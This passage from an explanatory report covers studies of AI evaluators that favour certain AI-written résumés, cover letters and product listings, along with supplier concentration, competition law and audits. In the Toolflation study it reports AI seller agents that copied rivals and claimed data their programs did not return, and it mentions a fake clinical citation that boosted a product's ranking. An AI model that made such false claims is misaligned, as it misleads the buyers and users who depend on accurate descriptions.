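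Voting reduced the bias more, but it may do so partly by adding chance. If the two small models chose at random, they would agree with each other and decide the result half the time, leaving the evaluator to decide the other half. That alone would cut GPT-4o's bias from 82 points to 41, which is most of the drop to the measured 30. It would also halve the evaluator's advantage over a coin toss in judging candidates. If the evaluator alone picks the better candidate 90% of the time, the panel would do so only 70% of the time (half of 90 plus half of 50).

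The small models' choices seem close to random. In the regression by Xu and colleagues, authorship and all the style measures together fit the 1B model's choices only 0.5% better than a coin toss, and the 3B model's choices 5.9% better. A model that usually answers "A" whatever the text says would also appear unbiased in this experiment, because the order of the summaries was random.

Chen and Xiao tested the 3B model on candidates of different ability. It gave the stronger candidate the higher score only 55% of the time, though ties counted as failures. Xu and colleagues could not measure this kind of error, because both summaries in each of their pairs described the same person, so neither choice was wrong.

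Before relying on such a panel, an employer would need to test it on candidates whose qualifications differ. Capable models that don't favor AI text would make better voters. In the summary rankings by Liu and colleagues, five recent models often placed the human text first, which suggests that such voters may exist, at least when the instructions name specific criteria.

### A second version for every applicant

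In the "two-ticket" scheme of Cohen and colleagues, the employer also rewrites every résumé. The evaluator's preference remains, but all candidates benefit from it. In the simulated shortlist, each human-written summary would gain a version written by the evaluator, like those the AI users had submitted. The AI users would lose their advantage, and no random votes would blur the differences between strong and weak candidates.

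The scheme works less well if applicants have a better writing model than the employer. GPT-4o chose summaries polished by DeepSeek and Llama over its own about three times out of four. An employer that used GPT-4o for both rewriting and screening would therefore still give an edge to applicants who had used those models. The employer could narrow the gap by rewriting each résumé with several models.

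The scheme also relies on rewrites changing only the style, and the polished summaries in the study by Xu and colleagues show how this can fail. One applicant hoped to "contribute to company success". Llama 3.2 1B was instructed to add no achievements, but it turned this hope into experience in "driving business growth". An employer would presumably use a larger model but would still need to check the rewrites, or it could shortlist people for claims they never made.

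## Cover letters from eleven AI models, and the risk of supplier concentration

The models in the study by Xu and colleagues showed little consistent favouritism when they compared their own résumé summaries with another model's. But if most applicants use AI, even a small difference between writer models could decide who gets some interviews and steer applicants towards a few suppliers. Pagan and colleagues measured such differences in November 2026 by having eleven models write cover letters for the same candidates.

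### How the study worked

The CVs and job adverts were real and came from public collections. The ten jobs ranged from primary school teacher to chief financial officer, and one was for an accountant. To find suitable candidates, the researchers used a program that turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They measured the similarity of two lists, a and b, by the cosine of the angle between them:

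similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

A value of 1 means that the lists point in the same direction. For each job, the researchers used the 25 CVs most similar to the advert as the strong candidates and 25 from the middle of the ranking as the weaker ones. They left out the least similar CVs because evaluators had easily rejected them in early tests.

Each of the eleven writer models wrote one letter for every candidate, for a total of 5,500. The models were prompted to write 350 to 400 words and to leave out anything they were unsure about. Nine of them, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, were hosted models, which run on a company's servers. The other two, Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-R1 8B, are small enough to run on a laptop.

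The nine hosted models also served as evaluators. They scored each candidate from 1 to 10 on the CV alone, on the letter alone and on both together, and made every evaluation four times. The CVs alone required 18,000 evaluations (500 candidates × 9 evaluators × 4 repeats). The other two conditions required 198,000 each, because every candidate had eleven letters, which brought the total to 414,000.

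No human wrote or judged any of the letters, so the study can't measure AI–AI bias or establish whether the favoured letters were better. The candidates had not applied for these jobs, and even the strong candidates' CVs scored only 4.2 on average, which the evaluators' instructions defined as relevant background without enough specific experience.

### How much the writer model mattered

The study's first measure is the preference gap, which compares the letters of one writer model with those of all eleven:

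preference gap = evaluator's average score for one writer's letters − its average score for all the letters

Suppose an evaluator gives the accountants' letters an average score of 5.0 and one model's letters an average of 5.4. That model's gap is +0.4. Every model wrote for the same candidates, so differences in the candidates' qualifications cancel out.

When the evaluators saw only the letters, the average gap ranged from +0.45 points for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash to −0.53 for Llama. Switching from the worst writer to the best added 0.98 points, about half the 1.89 points that separated strong candidates from weaker ones in this condition.

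With the CV added, the largest average gap was only +0.12 points, while the difference between strong and weaker candidates was 2.12 points. The gap was also smaller than the change when an evaluator assessed the same application again, which was typically about 0.3 points.

The ranking of the letter-writing models also changed. GPT-4o mini, an older and cheaper OpenAI model, fell from +0.44 to −0.05, while its successor GPT-5 mini rose from −0.12 to +0.12. So an applicant who chose a model by its results on letters alone could have chosen badly for an employer who also reads CVs.

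The second measure, the win rate, ignores the size of the lead. It takes two letters for the same candidate and counts how often one writer's letter gets the higher score, with ties as half a win. The researchers left out evaluations by either of the two models that wrote the letters. For some of the writers, the results were:

| Writer model | Preference gap, letter only | Average win rate, letter and CV |
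|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +0.45 | 56% |
| GPT-5 mini | −0.12 | 56% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.19 | 47% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | −0.26 | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.53 | 36% |

The nine hosted models all had win rates between 47% and 56%, so the choice among them mattered little. The two laptop models did clearly worse.

### How often a weaker candidate got ahead

A higher score matters to an applicant only if it changes who gets through, so the third measure, displacement, counts how often this happens. For each job, an evaluator first ranks the fifty candidates by their CVs alone. The top 25 then receive letters from one writer model, and the bottom 25 receive letters from another. The evaluator scores the applications again with the letters included. Each candidate who rises from the bottom half into the top half displaces someone who was there.

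Some candidates change places even when everyone uses the same writer model, because many scores are close together and evaluators are not perfectly consistent. This noise alone displaced about 8% of the top half, or two candidates out of 25. The researchers subtracted it to isolate the effect of using different models.

In the worst of the 110 pairings, the top half used Llama and the bottom half used DeepSeek V3.2. This difference in tools displaced a further 7.3% of candidates, or 1.8 out of 25, nearly doubling the number who lost their places. Some evaluators were more sensitive than average. With GPT-4o mini as the evaluator, the worst pairings displaced 3.2 candidates beyond the noise.

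Real applicants would rarely divide so neatly. If strong and weak candidates used the same mixture of models, some strong candidates would lose their places because of the models they used, and others would keep theirs because of them. The measure also assumes that half of the applicants are shortlisted. An employer who shortlists ten out of 100 accountants would have a different cut-off, and more or fewer candidates might be close to it.

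Pagan and colleagues call their estimates "almost certainly lower bounds", since applicants who use no AI should fall further behind. They base this expectation on the studies by Laurito and Xu and their colleagues, whose evaluators saw only the competing texts. Those evaluators might have penalised human writing much less if they had also read a CV.

### What the evaluators rewarded

To find out why some letters scored higher, the researchers measured nineteen features, including length, readability, emotional tone and similarity to the job advert. They used ridge regression to estimate how much each feature contributed to the score. Ridge regression is a form of linear regression that keeps the estimates small, which makes them more stable when features overlap.

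When evaluators saw only the letter, its similarity to the advert had the largest effect on its score. Letters one standard deviation closer to the advert tended to score about 0.83 points higher (a standard deviation measures how much the letters typically differ). Readability had the next largest effect, at 0.30 points. GPT-4o mini's letters were 0.59 standard deviations closer to the advert than average, which by itself predicts an advantage of about 0.49 points (0.59 × 0.83). Their actual advantage was 0.44 points.

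Some of the smaller preferences were more arbitrary. All nine evaluators favoured longer letters and marked down those with many paragraphs. They also rewarded both long words and easy reading, though almost no writer combined the two. DeepSeek-R1 8B's letters averaged 288 words, well short of the requested length, which helps to explain their low scores.

A qualified accountant's letter will mention many of the same tasks as an advert for an accountant, so an evaluator that rewards similarity to the advert may partly be rewarding real qualifications. But a writer model can also repeat the advert's wording when the candidate has little to offer. All eleven models did this to some extent, and their letters for weaker candidates leaned more towards the advert and less towards the CV. GPT-4o mini leaned furthest towards the advert, and its advantage disappeared when the evaluators were given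 the CV. The most likely reason is that the CV revealed that the letter's close fit to the job came partly from the advert.

Pagan and colleagues conclude that the text features account for nearly all of the writer model's effect on scores. They first predicted the scores from the job, each evaluator's usual strictness and the score it had given the CV alone. When evaluators saw both the CV and the cover letter, these factors explained about 91% of the variation. Adding the writer model's identity raised that by only 0.4 percentage points, and adding the text features instead raised it by just as much.

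This suggests that evaluators respond to a letter's visible features rather than to some hidden mark of the model that wrote it. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the researchers added the features and the writer's identity as alternatives rather than together. The features also differ between letters by the same model, so features and identity could explain different parts of the variation. A stricter test would add the writer's identity after the features and check whether the prediction still improved.

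If the conclusion is right, applicants can get much of the advantage without changing models, by asking for a longer letter with fewer paragraphs and more of the advert's terms. Suppliers can make the same changes, so none should keep a lead for long.

### Do poorer applicants lose?

Pagan and colleagues argue that the disadvantage falls mainly on poorer applicants, because those who can't pay to send requests to a hosted model through an API have only the free models they can run themselves. The two laptop models represent these applicants in the study.

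This premise doesn't hold for most people. ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek's chatbot all have free versions that run on the companies' servers, and people can use them in a browser without an API. OpenAI alone had 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, according to its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). That figure doesn't separate free users from paying ones, but it shows roughly how common hosted chatbots are. Running a model locally takes a fairly good laptop and some technical knowledge, so the people who do it may not be especially poor.

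The study also can't separate the effect of hosting from that of size. Both laptop models had about eight billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and Pagan and colleagues acknowledge that a small hosted model might have done just as badly. In that case, applicants would be disadvantaged by using a weak model, whether or not it was free.

Among the hosted models, paying more brought no obvious benefit. With the CV included, three cheaper models (GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash) had the largest preference gaps, ahead of the more expensive GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The gate tax for a good cover letter therefore looks low at present, at least in money.

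Poorer applicants could still run into the limits on free versions, and employers may receive more applications from people who pay for software that fills in forms for them. Testing the claim would require data on which tools people with different incomes use, and the study has none.

### When a preference favours one supplier

Applicants who want a high rating from an AI evaluator could all end up using the same supplier, which could then raise its prices. This is more likely if each evaluator favours text from its own supplier's models than if all evaluators favour the same kind of text, which any supplier could provide.

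Suppose two companies, A and B, each sell both an evaluator and a writing tool. A share q of employers screen with A's evaluator and the rest with B's. Each evaluator adds b points to letters from its own company's tool. In addition, both evaluators give B's letters d extra points because they share a taste for that style. An applicant who doesn't know which evaluator an employer uses does better with A's tool if

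q × b > (1 − q) × b + d

which is the same as

q > 1/2 + d/(2b)

If there is no shared taste (d = 0), applicants should all use the tool of whichever company screens for more employers. A company with 60% of the screening market could get all the writing market. If b is 0.1 points and d is 0.05, A needs more than 75% of the screening market for its tool to be the better choice. If d is at least as large as b, applicants have no reason to prefer A, whatever its share.

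Applicants who know which evaluator an employer uses can choose a tool for each application. If b is larger than d, the writing market would then split in the same proportions as the screening market. Disclosing the evaluator could therefore limit concentration, though it would also help applicants tailor their letters to it.

The evaluators showed some shared preference for certain writers and some preference for their own letters. When they saw only the letters, they largely agreed about which writers were best, with an average rank correlation of 0.63, where 1 would mean identical rankings. With the CV included, the correlation fell to 0.27, and three models gave their own letters noticeably higher scores: DeepSeek V4 Flash (+0.22), GPT-5 mini (+0.19) and Gemini 3.5 Flash (+0.14). But the other evaluators liked these writers too. After subtracting each writer's average gap, each model's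 extra preference for its own letters was only about 0.12, 0.07 and 0.02 points, respectively.

The preference is so small that an applicant who doesn't know which evaluator will be used gains little by guessing. If b is 0.1 and A has 60% of the screening market, choosing A's tool over an equally good one from B adds an average of 0.02 points. The leading models for writing letters came from three different companies and scored within about 0.02 points of each other. These results give little reason to think that cover letters will push applicants towards a single supplier.

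Concentration could still arise if a supplier's advantage were larger or harder to copy. In the adoption game with 100 accountants, the last one without AI lost $57. If only one company could produce the favoured style, it could charge each accountant nearly that much, minus the value of their time. Competition from other companies that could produce it would push the price down towards their costs. The evaluator's preference creates the gate tax either way, but only a company without close rivals can turn most of it into profit.

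### Companies that sell to both sides

A company that sells both a screener and a writing tool has advantages over one that sells only one of them. It knows which evaluator an employer uses and could tailor its letters to that evaluator. It could also make its screener favor its own tool's letters by accident, for example by training both products on the same examples of good applications. And it has less reason to correct a preference in the screener that makes its writing tool more attractive.

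Employers may stop using the screener if it favours weak candidates who wrote their cover letters with the right AI model. But they lose little if its preference only decides between similar candidates.

LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, now sells automated tools to both job applicants and recruiters. In June 2026 it introduced Premium Apply Assistant, which fills in applications for paying members and can add a cover letter, as Hutchinson (2026) reported in *LinkedIn automates job application process for premium users*. In October it announced Hiring Assistant 2, a new version of its AI agent for recruiters, which it planned to roll out from November. LinkedIn says more than 20,000 companies use its hiring agents.

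According to LinkedIn, recruiters using Hiring Assistant can find qualified candidates while reviewing 83% fewer profiles, and applicants the tool rates as top matches are 2.6 times as likely to get an interview as those it rates lower. The second figure suggests that a small change in a rating could matter to an applicant. It can't show that the ratings are accurate, because recruiters see them and may follow them.

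None of this is evidence that Hiring Assistant favours letters from LinkedIn's own writing tool. The new version also considers identity checks, answers to screening questions and work experience, so the prose of a letter should matter less. The two products may also use different language models. Holmes reports in *LinkedIn Swapped Out Some OpenAI Models to Keep Its Server Costs Flat* that LinkedIn replaced some of its OpenAI models to hold down server costs. An applicant who tried to use the same model as the employer could therefore choose one that LinkedIn had already dropped.

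In September 2025, OpenAI announced plans for an AI-powered platform to match employers with candidates who have AI skills, and for a programme to certify ten million Americans by 2030 (Fortune, 2025). It said the platform could be ready by mid-2026. At least the certification programme has started, as OpenAI launched its first courses in December 2025.

Fidji Simo, who runs OpenAI's applications business, described the platform as more than a list of vacancies. In an interview quoted by Built In, Simo imagined candidates talking about what they can offer and demonstrating it with a certificate. OpenAI would then match them with employers. Cover letters might matter less in such a system, but OpenAI would supply the certificate, the matching and a popular writing tool. It could then favour its own customers through its choice of credentials, regardless of how its models rated their writing.

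Large marketplaces have a similar structure. Amazon introduced an AI tool that writes product listings for sellers in 2023 and an AI shopping assistant for buyers in 2024. If the assistant favoured listings written with Amazon's tool, sellers would have a reason to use that tool even if another wrote more useful descriptions. This would concentrate the market for writing tools, a separate issue from whether shopping agents concentrate sales on a few products.

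### The Google Shopping case

In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for favouring its own price-comparison service, Google Shopping, in its search results. Google showed this service in a prominent box at the top of the results, while its algorithms pushed rival services down. Even the highest-ranked rival appeared, on average, on the fourth page. The EU's Court of Justice upheld the decision in 2024.

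A platform that both screens applicants and sells them a writing tool would have the same conflict of interest. It would control a ranking that users of rival writing tools depend on, and could earn more by tilting it against them. Those applicants would then get fewer interviews.

The mechanism would be different, though. Google designed a separate box for its own service and exempted that service from the algorithms that demoted its rivals. A screener that favored prose from its own company's models would apply the same instructions to every letter. The preference could come from the model's training data, so nobody would have to intend the result or even know about it.

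Lack of intent wouldn't by itself be a defence, because under EU law a dominant company can abuse its position without meaning to. The other parts of a case would be harder to prove. The Commission would have to show that the company was dominant, and that its conduct departed from normal competition and could harm competitors. The Court of Justice said in 2024 that a dominant company doesn't break the law merely by favouring its own products, and that the circumstances matter. An extra 0.1 points for letters written by the company's own model would be weak evidence of harm to rival writing tools.

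The EU's Digital Markets Act is stricter for the largest platforms. It forbids them to rank their own products and services above similar ones from other companies, and regulators don't have to prove harm to competition in each case. The act covers LinkedIn's social network. However, a recruiter's software ranks applicants, not writing tools, and it's doubtful that an applicant who used LinkedIn's tool would count as a LinkedIn product.

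The remedy would also differ. Regulators could tell Google to treat rival services like its own and then check where those services appeared on the page. A screener already nominally treats every letter the same, so a regulator would have to send it test letters and compare the scores.

### Model-of-origin audits and hiring law

Pagan and colleagues propose a "model-of-origin audit". An auditor would take a set of CVs, have several models write a letter for each, and give all the applications to the employer's evaluator. If the scores or the shortlist changed depending on which model wrote the letter, the employer would know that applicants' choice of tool affected its decisions. Repeating the study's procedure for one evaluator and one job would take only 2,200 evaluations (50 candidates × 11 letters × 4 repeats).

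An audit of an AI evaluator has to use the same documents as the employer. Pagan and colleagues had nine evaluators each rank the eleven letters for every candidate, then added up how far each writer's average rank was from the middle. An evaluator with no preference would score close to zero. With letters alone, Gemini 3.5 Flash was the most biased, at 11.2. With the CV included, it was the least biased, at 6.3, while DeepSeek V3.2 rose from 10.7 to 14.9 and became the most biased. An employer that uses CVs but tested the evaluators only on letters could have rejected the least biased one.

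Adding letters written by people and having human judges rate a sample would also help check whether the evaluator's preferences are justified. An audit can go out of date quickly because companies such as LinkedIn change their models.

Pagan and colleagues also advise using different models to help applicants write and to screen them. A platform that provides both tools could do this, but an ordinary employer doesn't control which tools its applicants use. For that employer, choosing a less sensitive evaluator and giving it the CV are more practical.

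Existing audits of hiring software mostly don't check whether it favors cover letters written by certain AI models. New York City, for example, requires employers that use such software to have an independent auditor compare selection rates by sex, race and ethnicity. That comparison can miss this preference unless the groups happen to use different models. Employers can't easily find it in their own records either, because they don't usually know which model an applicant used.

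The EU AI Act might provide a way to require broader tests. DLA Piper's *The Digital AI Omnibus* explains that the Act classifies software for recruitment and candidate selection as high-risk, so developers and employers have to meet additional requirements. These were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. Parliament approved the delay on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, so that the necessary standards could be ready first, according to its *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026).

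The member states gave their final approval on 29 June, Forkast reported. The change was in force by the end of July, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The requirements for hiring software now start on 2 December 2027. The duty to tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot still starts in August 2026, but it does little for applicants whose résumés go to a program they never interact with.

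Even then, the act may not require a model-of-origin audit. Its rules on training and test data require developers to look for biases that could affect health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to illegal discrimination, and users of a particular chatbot are not a protected group. A regulator might have more success with the act's requirement that high-risk systems be accurate, since a screener that ranks weaker candidates higher because of their writing tool is inaccurate about who is qualified.

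The amendment also gives companies a wider legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. This could help with audits for racial discrimination, which may require sensitive information about real applicants. A model-of-origin audit doesn't require such information, because the auditor produces the letters and knows which model wrote each one. An employer could therefore run one now, without waiting for 2027.

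## Product listings rewritten for AI shopping agents

In the cover-letter study by Pagan and colleagues, the choice of writer model mattered much less when the evaluators also saw a CV. A shopping agent, an AI system that finds products for a user and sometimes pays for them, can likewise consider information beyond a listing's wording, such as prices, ratings and reviews. The product tests by Laurito and colleagues left these out.

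### Who buys through agents

Most of the agents that place orders are new. Meta introduced its personal agent, Muse, in September 2026. By the last week of November, Muse accounted for 53% of the agent orders in Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), which covers the shops whose orders Forter screens for fraud. xAI's Grok placed 19%, OpenAI's ChatGPT 18% and an agent from the startup Instinct 6%. About 80% of agent orders went through a shop's ordinary web pages, where the agent browses and fills in forms as a person would. For the rest, the shop gave the agent direct access to its checkout.

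Forter counted 197 times as many agent orders over the holiday weekend as in the 2025 peak season, but the base was tiny. The head of the marketing company Accenture Song said agents made fewer than 1% of US purchases over Black Friday and Cyber Monday, according to *Top AI execs dissect the great uneven adoption* (Lichtenberg, 2026). *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the payment company Stripe recorded only $20 million in agent orders. That is about 0.05% of the $40 billion in total payments Stripe processed over the same days a year earlier.

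Far more people ask AI what to buy than let it make the purchase. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) cites a survey in which 54% of adults had used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23% trusted it to handle a transaction. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reports that AI services sent 91% more visits to US retail sites on Cyber Monday than a year earlier, and that these visits were 72% more likely than others to end in a purchase, up from 17% the year before. AI assistants still account for under 1% of retailers' web traffic, according to a Bain analysis that Wahba cites. Sellers have a reason to get the assistant to recommend their products whether or not it also makes the purchase, because shoppers may never see products it doesn't recommend.

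### The ACES shop

*Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) describes how Amazon's assistant Rufus, ChatGPT's shopping feature and Google's AI Mode first retrieve a set of candidate products and then choose among them. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* introduces a mock shop called ACES to study the second step.

Each page of the shop showed eight real Amazon products of one type, such as staplers or toothpaste, in two rows of four. Three AI buyers (Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) received a screenshot and an instruction to pick a good product for a typical person. The researchers generated 500 versions of the page for each of eight product types by shuffling the positions, changing the prices, ratings and review counts, and assigning badges such as "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick" at random. Because these changes were unrelated to the products' quality, differences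 in quality could not explain their effect on the buyers' choices.

To estimate the effects, the researchers used a conditional logit model, the same kind of regression that Xu and colleagues applied to résumés. It gives every product a score U, which adds up the effects of position, badges, price, rating and reviews, plus the product's own appeal. The chance that the buyer picks product j is then

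chance of j = e^(Uⱼ) / (e^(U₁) + e^(U₂) + … + e^(U₈))

For Claude Sonnet 4, the "Overall Pick" badge adds 1.06 to a product's score, which multiplies its odds by e^1.06, or about 2.9. A product with a 10% chance has odds of 1 to 9, so the badge raises them to 2.9 to 9, or a chance of about 24%. The table applies the same calculation to other changes, always starting from 10%:

| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
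|---|---|---|---|
| "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Move from bottom row to top row | 27.4% | 24.0% | 13.5% |
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Twice as many reviews | 12.9% | 15.6% | 13.6% |
| Price 10% lower | 11.6% | 11.6% | 12.3% |
| "Sponsored" badge | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |

A listing's position affects the models' choices far more than a modest discount does, although it carries no information about the product. GPT-4.1 favours the leftmost column, Claude Sonnet 4 the two in the middle and Gemini 2.5 Flash the two on the right. Telling the models to ignore position made little difference. Strong position effects remained when the models received the products as a plain data list, so the effects don't depend on how a model reads a screenshot.

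### One seller rewrites a title

The researchers then tested how much a seller could gain by changing only a product's title. For each product type, an AI buyer first made 200 choices, with the products' positions shuffled each time. The researchers picked one product at random from those that had sold at least once. They gave GPT-4.1, acting for the seller, a screenshot of the shop, the product's features and the sales of all eight products. They asked it for a title that would appeal more to the AI buyer, without invented features or irrelevant keywords. The buyer then made another 200 choices with the new title, using the same sequence of shuffled pages.

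| AI buyer | Average gain in market share | Largest gains |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.7 points | Toilet paper 15.4, phone cover 9.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.6 points | Mousepad 21.8, office lamp 16.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.8 points | Phone cover 23.6, toothpaste 9.0 |

For a product with a 10% share, the average gain is roughly what it would get from doubling its number of reviews. But three quarters of the product–model pairs showed no statistically significant change. Some of those titles may still have helped a little, since a difference of a few points can easily go undetected with 200 choices before and after.

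The mousepad's long original title described it as a desk pad protector, a mouse pad, a desk mat, a desk blotter and a writing pad. The new title was shorter, added the word "Large" and moved "Non-Slip" and "Waterproof" closer to the front. The rewrite raised its result by 21.8 points with GPT-4.1, whose purchases had guided the rewrite, but by 5.3 with Claude Sonnet 4 and a statistically insignificant 2.0 with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

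These gains don't measure a preference for AI writing. The original titles came from Amazon, and nobody checked whether people had written them. GPT-4.1 also had sales figures that an ordinary seller might lack, and it was writing for a particular buyer. A human copywriter with the same information might have done as well. There is also little sign that GPT-4.1 favored its own writing. It favored the titles it had written slightly more than the other buyers did, but the differences between the three averages are within the margin of error.

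*E-GEO* (2025) matched 13,746 detailed shopping requests with Amazon listings and tested rewrites of those listings on five AI systems that rank products. Rewriting instructions that a program had repeatedly improved beat all fifteen sets that the researchers had written by hand, by a substantial margin. Language models wrote all the rewrites, so AI style alone can't explain the difference.

The ACES experiment had no human baseline either, so the new titles might have attracted people too. The researchers acknowledge this and point out that the three models differ so much from one another that most of them must also differ from human shoppers. This is good reason to expect some bias, but it doesn't show that the bias favours AI text. The buyers also had no information about what the user wanted, so the title probably influenced them more than it would a shopper with a specific request.

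For now, few sellers would earn much from such a title. If agents place 1% of orders, a gain of 5.6 points among agents adds only 0.056 points to the seller's overall share, and a loss of 0.06 points among human shoppers would cancel it. Lichtenberg reports that Accenture Song's chief executive expects agents to make about 10% of purchases around Cyber Monday next year. At that level, such a title would raise the seller's overall share as long as it lost less than about 0.6 points among human shoppers.

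### When many sellers rewrite

Only one seller adapted in the ACES experiment. Suppose instead that eight equally good products each have 12.5% of sales, and that a better title would raise any one of them by 5.6 percentage points, to 18.1%. In the choice model, the better title multiplies a product's odds of being chosen by 1.55. If all eight sellers use better titles, each is back at 12.5%. If seven do and one keeps the old title, that seller gets 8.5%, about a third less. The sellers face the same dilemma as the accountants in the adoption game, except that better titles help some products much more than others, so a few sellers could stay ahead after everyone has adapted.

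In experiments with competing sellers, *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) found that the first brand to optimise its text for an AI recommender gained a lot, but its advantage shrank as rivals copied it. A made-up clinical citation, which costs nothing to write, was worth as much as a real improvement of 0.17 rating points, so sellers might go further than ACES allowed. Gains also shrink with adoption in AI search, where *Beyond the Vacuum* (2026) found that some rewriting methods left a page worse off than before once 80% of its rivals had rewritten theirs.

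In *Toolflation* (Tang, Bai et al., 2026), ten AI sellers rewrote their listings nineteen times. The products were real programs that fetch data from Amazon or Instagram, and the buyers were AI agents that needed a program to answer a question, such as how an item ranks among bestsellers. The researchers had already run every program on every question, so they knew which programs could answer which questions. Buyers saw only descriptions of up to 300 characters, with no prices, reviews or brand names. Each seller saw its rivals' descriptions and sales, and was told only to win more selections in the next round.

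In each market, the same model wrote all ten descriptions. The table shows the share of choices that went to the most capable program at the end:

| Model writing the descriptions | Amazon data (63% at the start) | Instagram data (80% at the start) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 75% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 49% | 65% |
| Grok 4.6 | 47% | 43% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21% | 86% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 11% | 16% |

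After the descriptions were rewritten, the best program lost at least ten points in seven of the ten cases. But with four of the five models, this did buyers little harm, because they mostly switched to other programs that could answer. In 11 of the 16 markets run with these models, buyers got more answers than before, since the new descriptions listed what each program returned.

The Gemini sellers copied the most popular descriptions and claimed data their programs didn't provide. Eventually the descriptions were so alike that 61 to 79% of the time, buyers took whichever program was listed first. On the Amazon questions, buyers' success rate fell from 89% to about 30%, close to the 28% expected from choosing at random. When one added sentence asked sellers to claim only what their programs returned, they exaggerated only mildly.

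A shop that sells ordinary goods has reviews, returns and prices, which should make false listings less profitable. Tang and colleagues deliberately removed such evidence, so their result shows how text can fail when buyers have no other information. They suggest that a marketplace could display its own records of what each program returns. As in the signalling models, the pressure didn't require a preference for AI style, since a person could have written the same claims.

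### When many shoppers use the same agent

Human shoppers differ in taste, which spreads sales across products. Suppose 600 of 1,000 shoppers prefer stapler A and 400 prefer stapler B. If they all leave the choice to one agent that consistently judges A slightly better, A could sell nearly 1,000. The seller of B would then lose almost all its sales because of a small difference in one model's judgment, and nearly 400 shoppers would get a stapler they like less.

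ACES found signs of such concentration. In 1,000 trials for each product type, some products never sold, including staplers from Amazon Basics and Arrow. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the Fitbit Inspire fitness watch 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each chose it about 25% of the time. If shoppers were split equally among the three models, the watch would get about 32% of sales, so a variety of agents can reduce the concentration.

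Real sales could be more or less concentrated than sales in the trials. The trials shuffled the products' positions, which spread out the choices, whereas a shop may keep the same products at the top of the page all day. But real shoppers can also give their agents different instructions, which should lead to more varied purchases. When the researchers added that the user was price-sensitive, a 10% discount raised a product's odds of being chosen by 81 to 165%, compared with about 20% under the original instruction.

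The agent a shopper uses can determine which seller wins. Tang and colleagues tested this with the Amazon programs. With GPT-5.6 Sol writing the descriptions, the most capable program ended with 90% of the choices when Anthropic's agent was the buyer, but only 8% when OpenAI's was. The sellers started from the same descriptions but rewrote them separately for each buyer, so differences in wording may explain some of the gap. Muse's large share of agent orders gives sellers a reason to write for Muse first. But a single dominant agent would at least save them from writing for several models that favor different descriptions.

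The pressure to adopt AI rewriting depends on how the agent already ranks the product. A seller near the top can gain a lot from a slightly better title. A new title may not be enough for a product the agent never chooses, but the ACES seller experiment didn't test this because it excluded products without sales.

### When the agent's model changes

An agent's preferences can change when its developer updates the model. During the ACES study, Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release. The researchers repeated the trials with the same products and found different bestsellers. The top office lamp changed from TORCHSTAR to SUNMORY, and the top toilet paper from Cottonelle to Angel Soft. A Fitbit Versa watch lost 25 percentage points of market share and a Kenmore washing machine nearly 26. The model also went from slightly favouring the bottom row of the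 page to favouring the top.

The researchers call such updates demand shocks because they shift sales even though neither the products nor the shoppers have changed. Preferences were steadier between updates. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 each behaved almost the same in late September 2025 as in August, although Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the top row more strongly by late September.

A seller who has tuned a title to one model may have to start again when that model is updated. The ACES paper recommends continuous monitoring for this reason, though it doesn't test whether the rewritten titles lost their advantage under the new Gemini. If they do lose it, the gate tax becomes a recurring cost. Suppose a rewrite costs $300, including the time to test it, and brings in $100 of extra profit a month. It pays for itself in three months, but if an update wipes out the advantage after two, the seller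 loses $100.

Frequent model updates therefore discourage sellers who rewrite by hand and favour those who can test and change thousands of listings automatically. They also make it harder for one style of listing to become locked in, since each new model may select products that the old one did not.

### Tools for sellers

Amazon already offers sellers an AI tool that writes listings, and other companies are building tools to find out what shopping agents respond to. *Agentic Share-of-Search* (Ghose Chowdhury, 2026) describes a prototype that queries several AI assistants for product recommendations every week and measures how often each retailer appears. It compares the products that appear with those that don't and recommends which feature the seller should change, such as the keywords in a title, the number of images or the price.

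The advice is not yet reliable. In each of 100 trials, Ghose Chowdhury worsened one of 14 features in the data for a retailer's products and checked whether the tool identified it. The tool did so 39 times, compared with about seven expected by chance. Because it relies on correlations, it can flag a feature that successful products happen to share but that isn't the reason they succeed. A seller might then pay for a new title when the assistant was responding to a well-known brand.

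Some changes that agents reward have little to do with prose. Forter offers shops a free check of whether agents can read their prices, stock and product data and complete the checkout. In a test by Visa that Wahba describes, 22 agents shopped for a television, a laptop and a hair appliance, and only 57% of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion. Many agents failed to ask about the shopper's needs, such as whether the television had to work with games. A seller could help an agent choose correctly by stating plainly in the listing whether a television works with games, and wouldn't need a language model to do it.

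## Web pages written for AI search, compared with search-engine optimization

Website owners have tailored pages to search engines since the 1990s, just as sellers now rewrite listings for shopping agents. Early search engines ranked pages largely by the words on them, so owners repeated popular search terms, sometimes in white text on a white background so that only the search engine would read them. Google also counted links from other pages, so owners started buying and swapping links. Agencies sold this work as search-engine optimization (SEO), and software companies sold tools that tracked a site's rankings.

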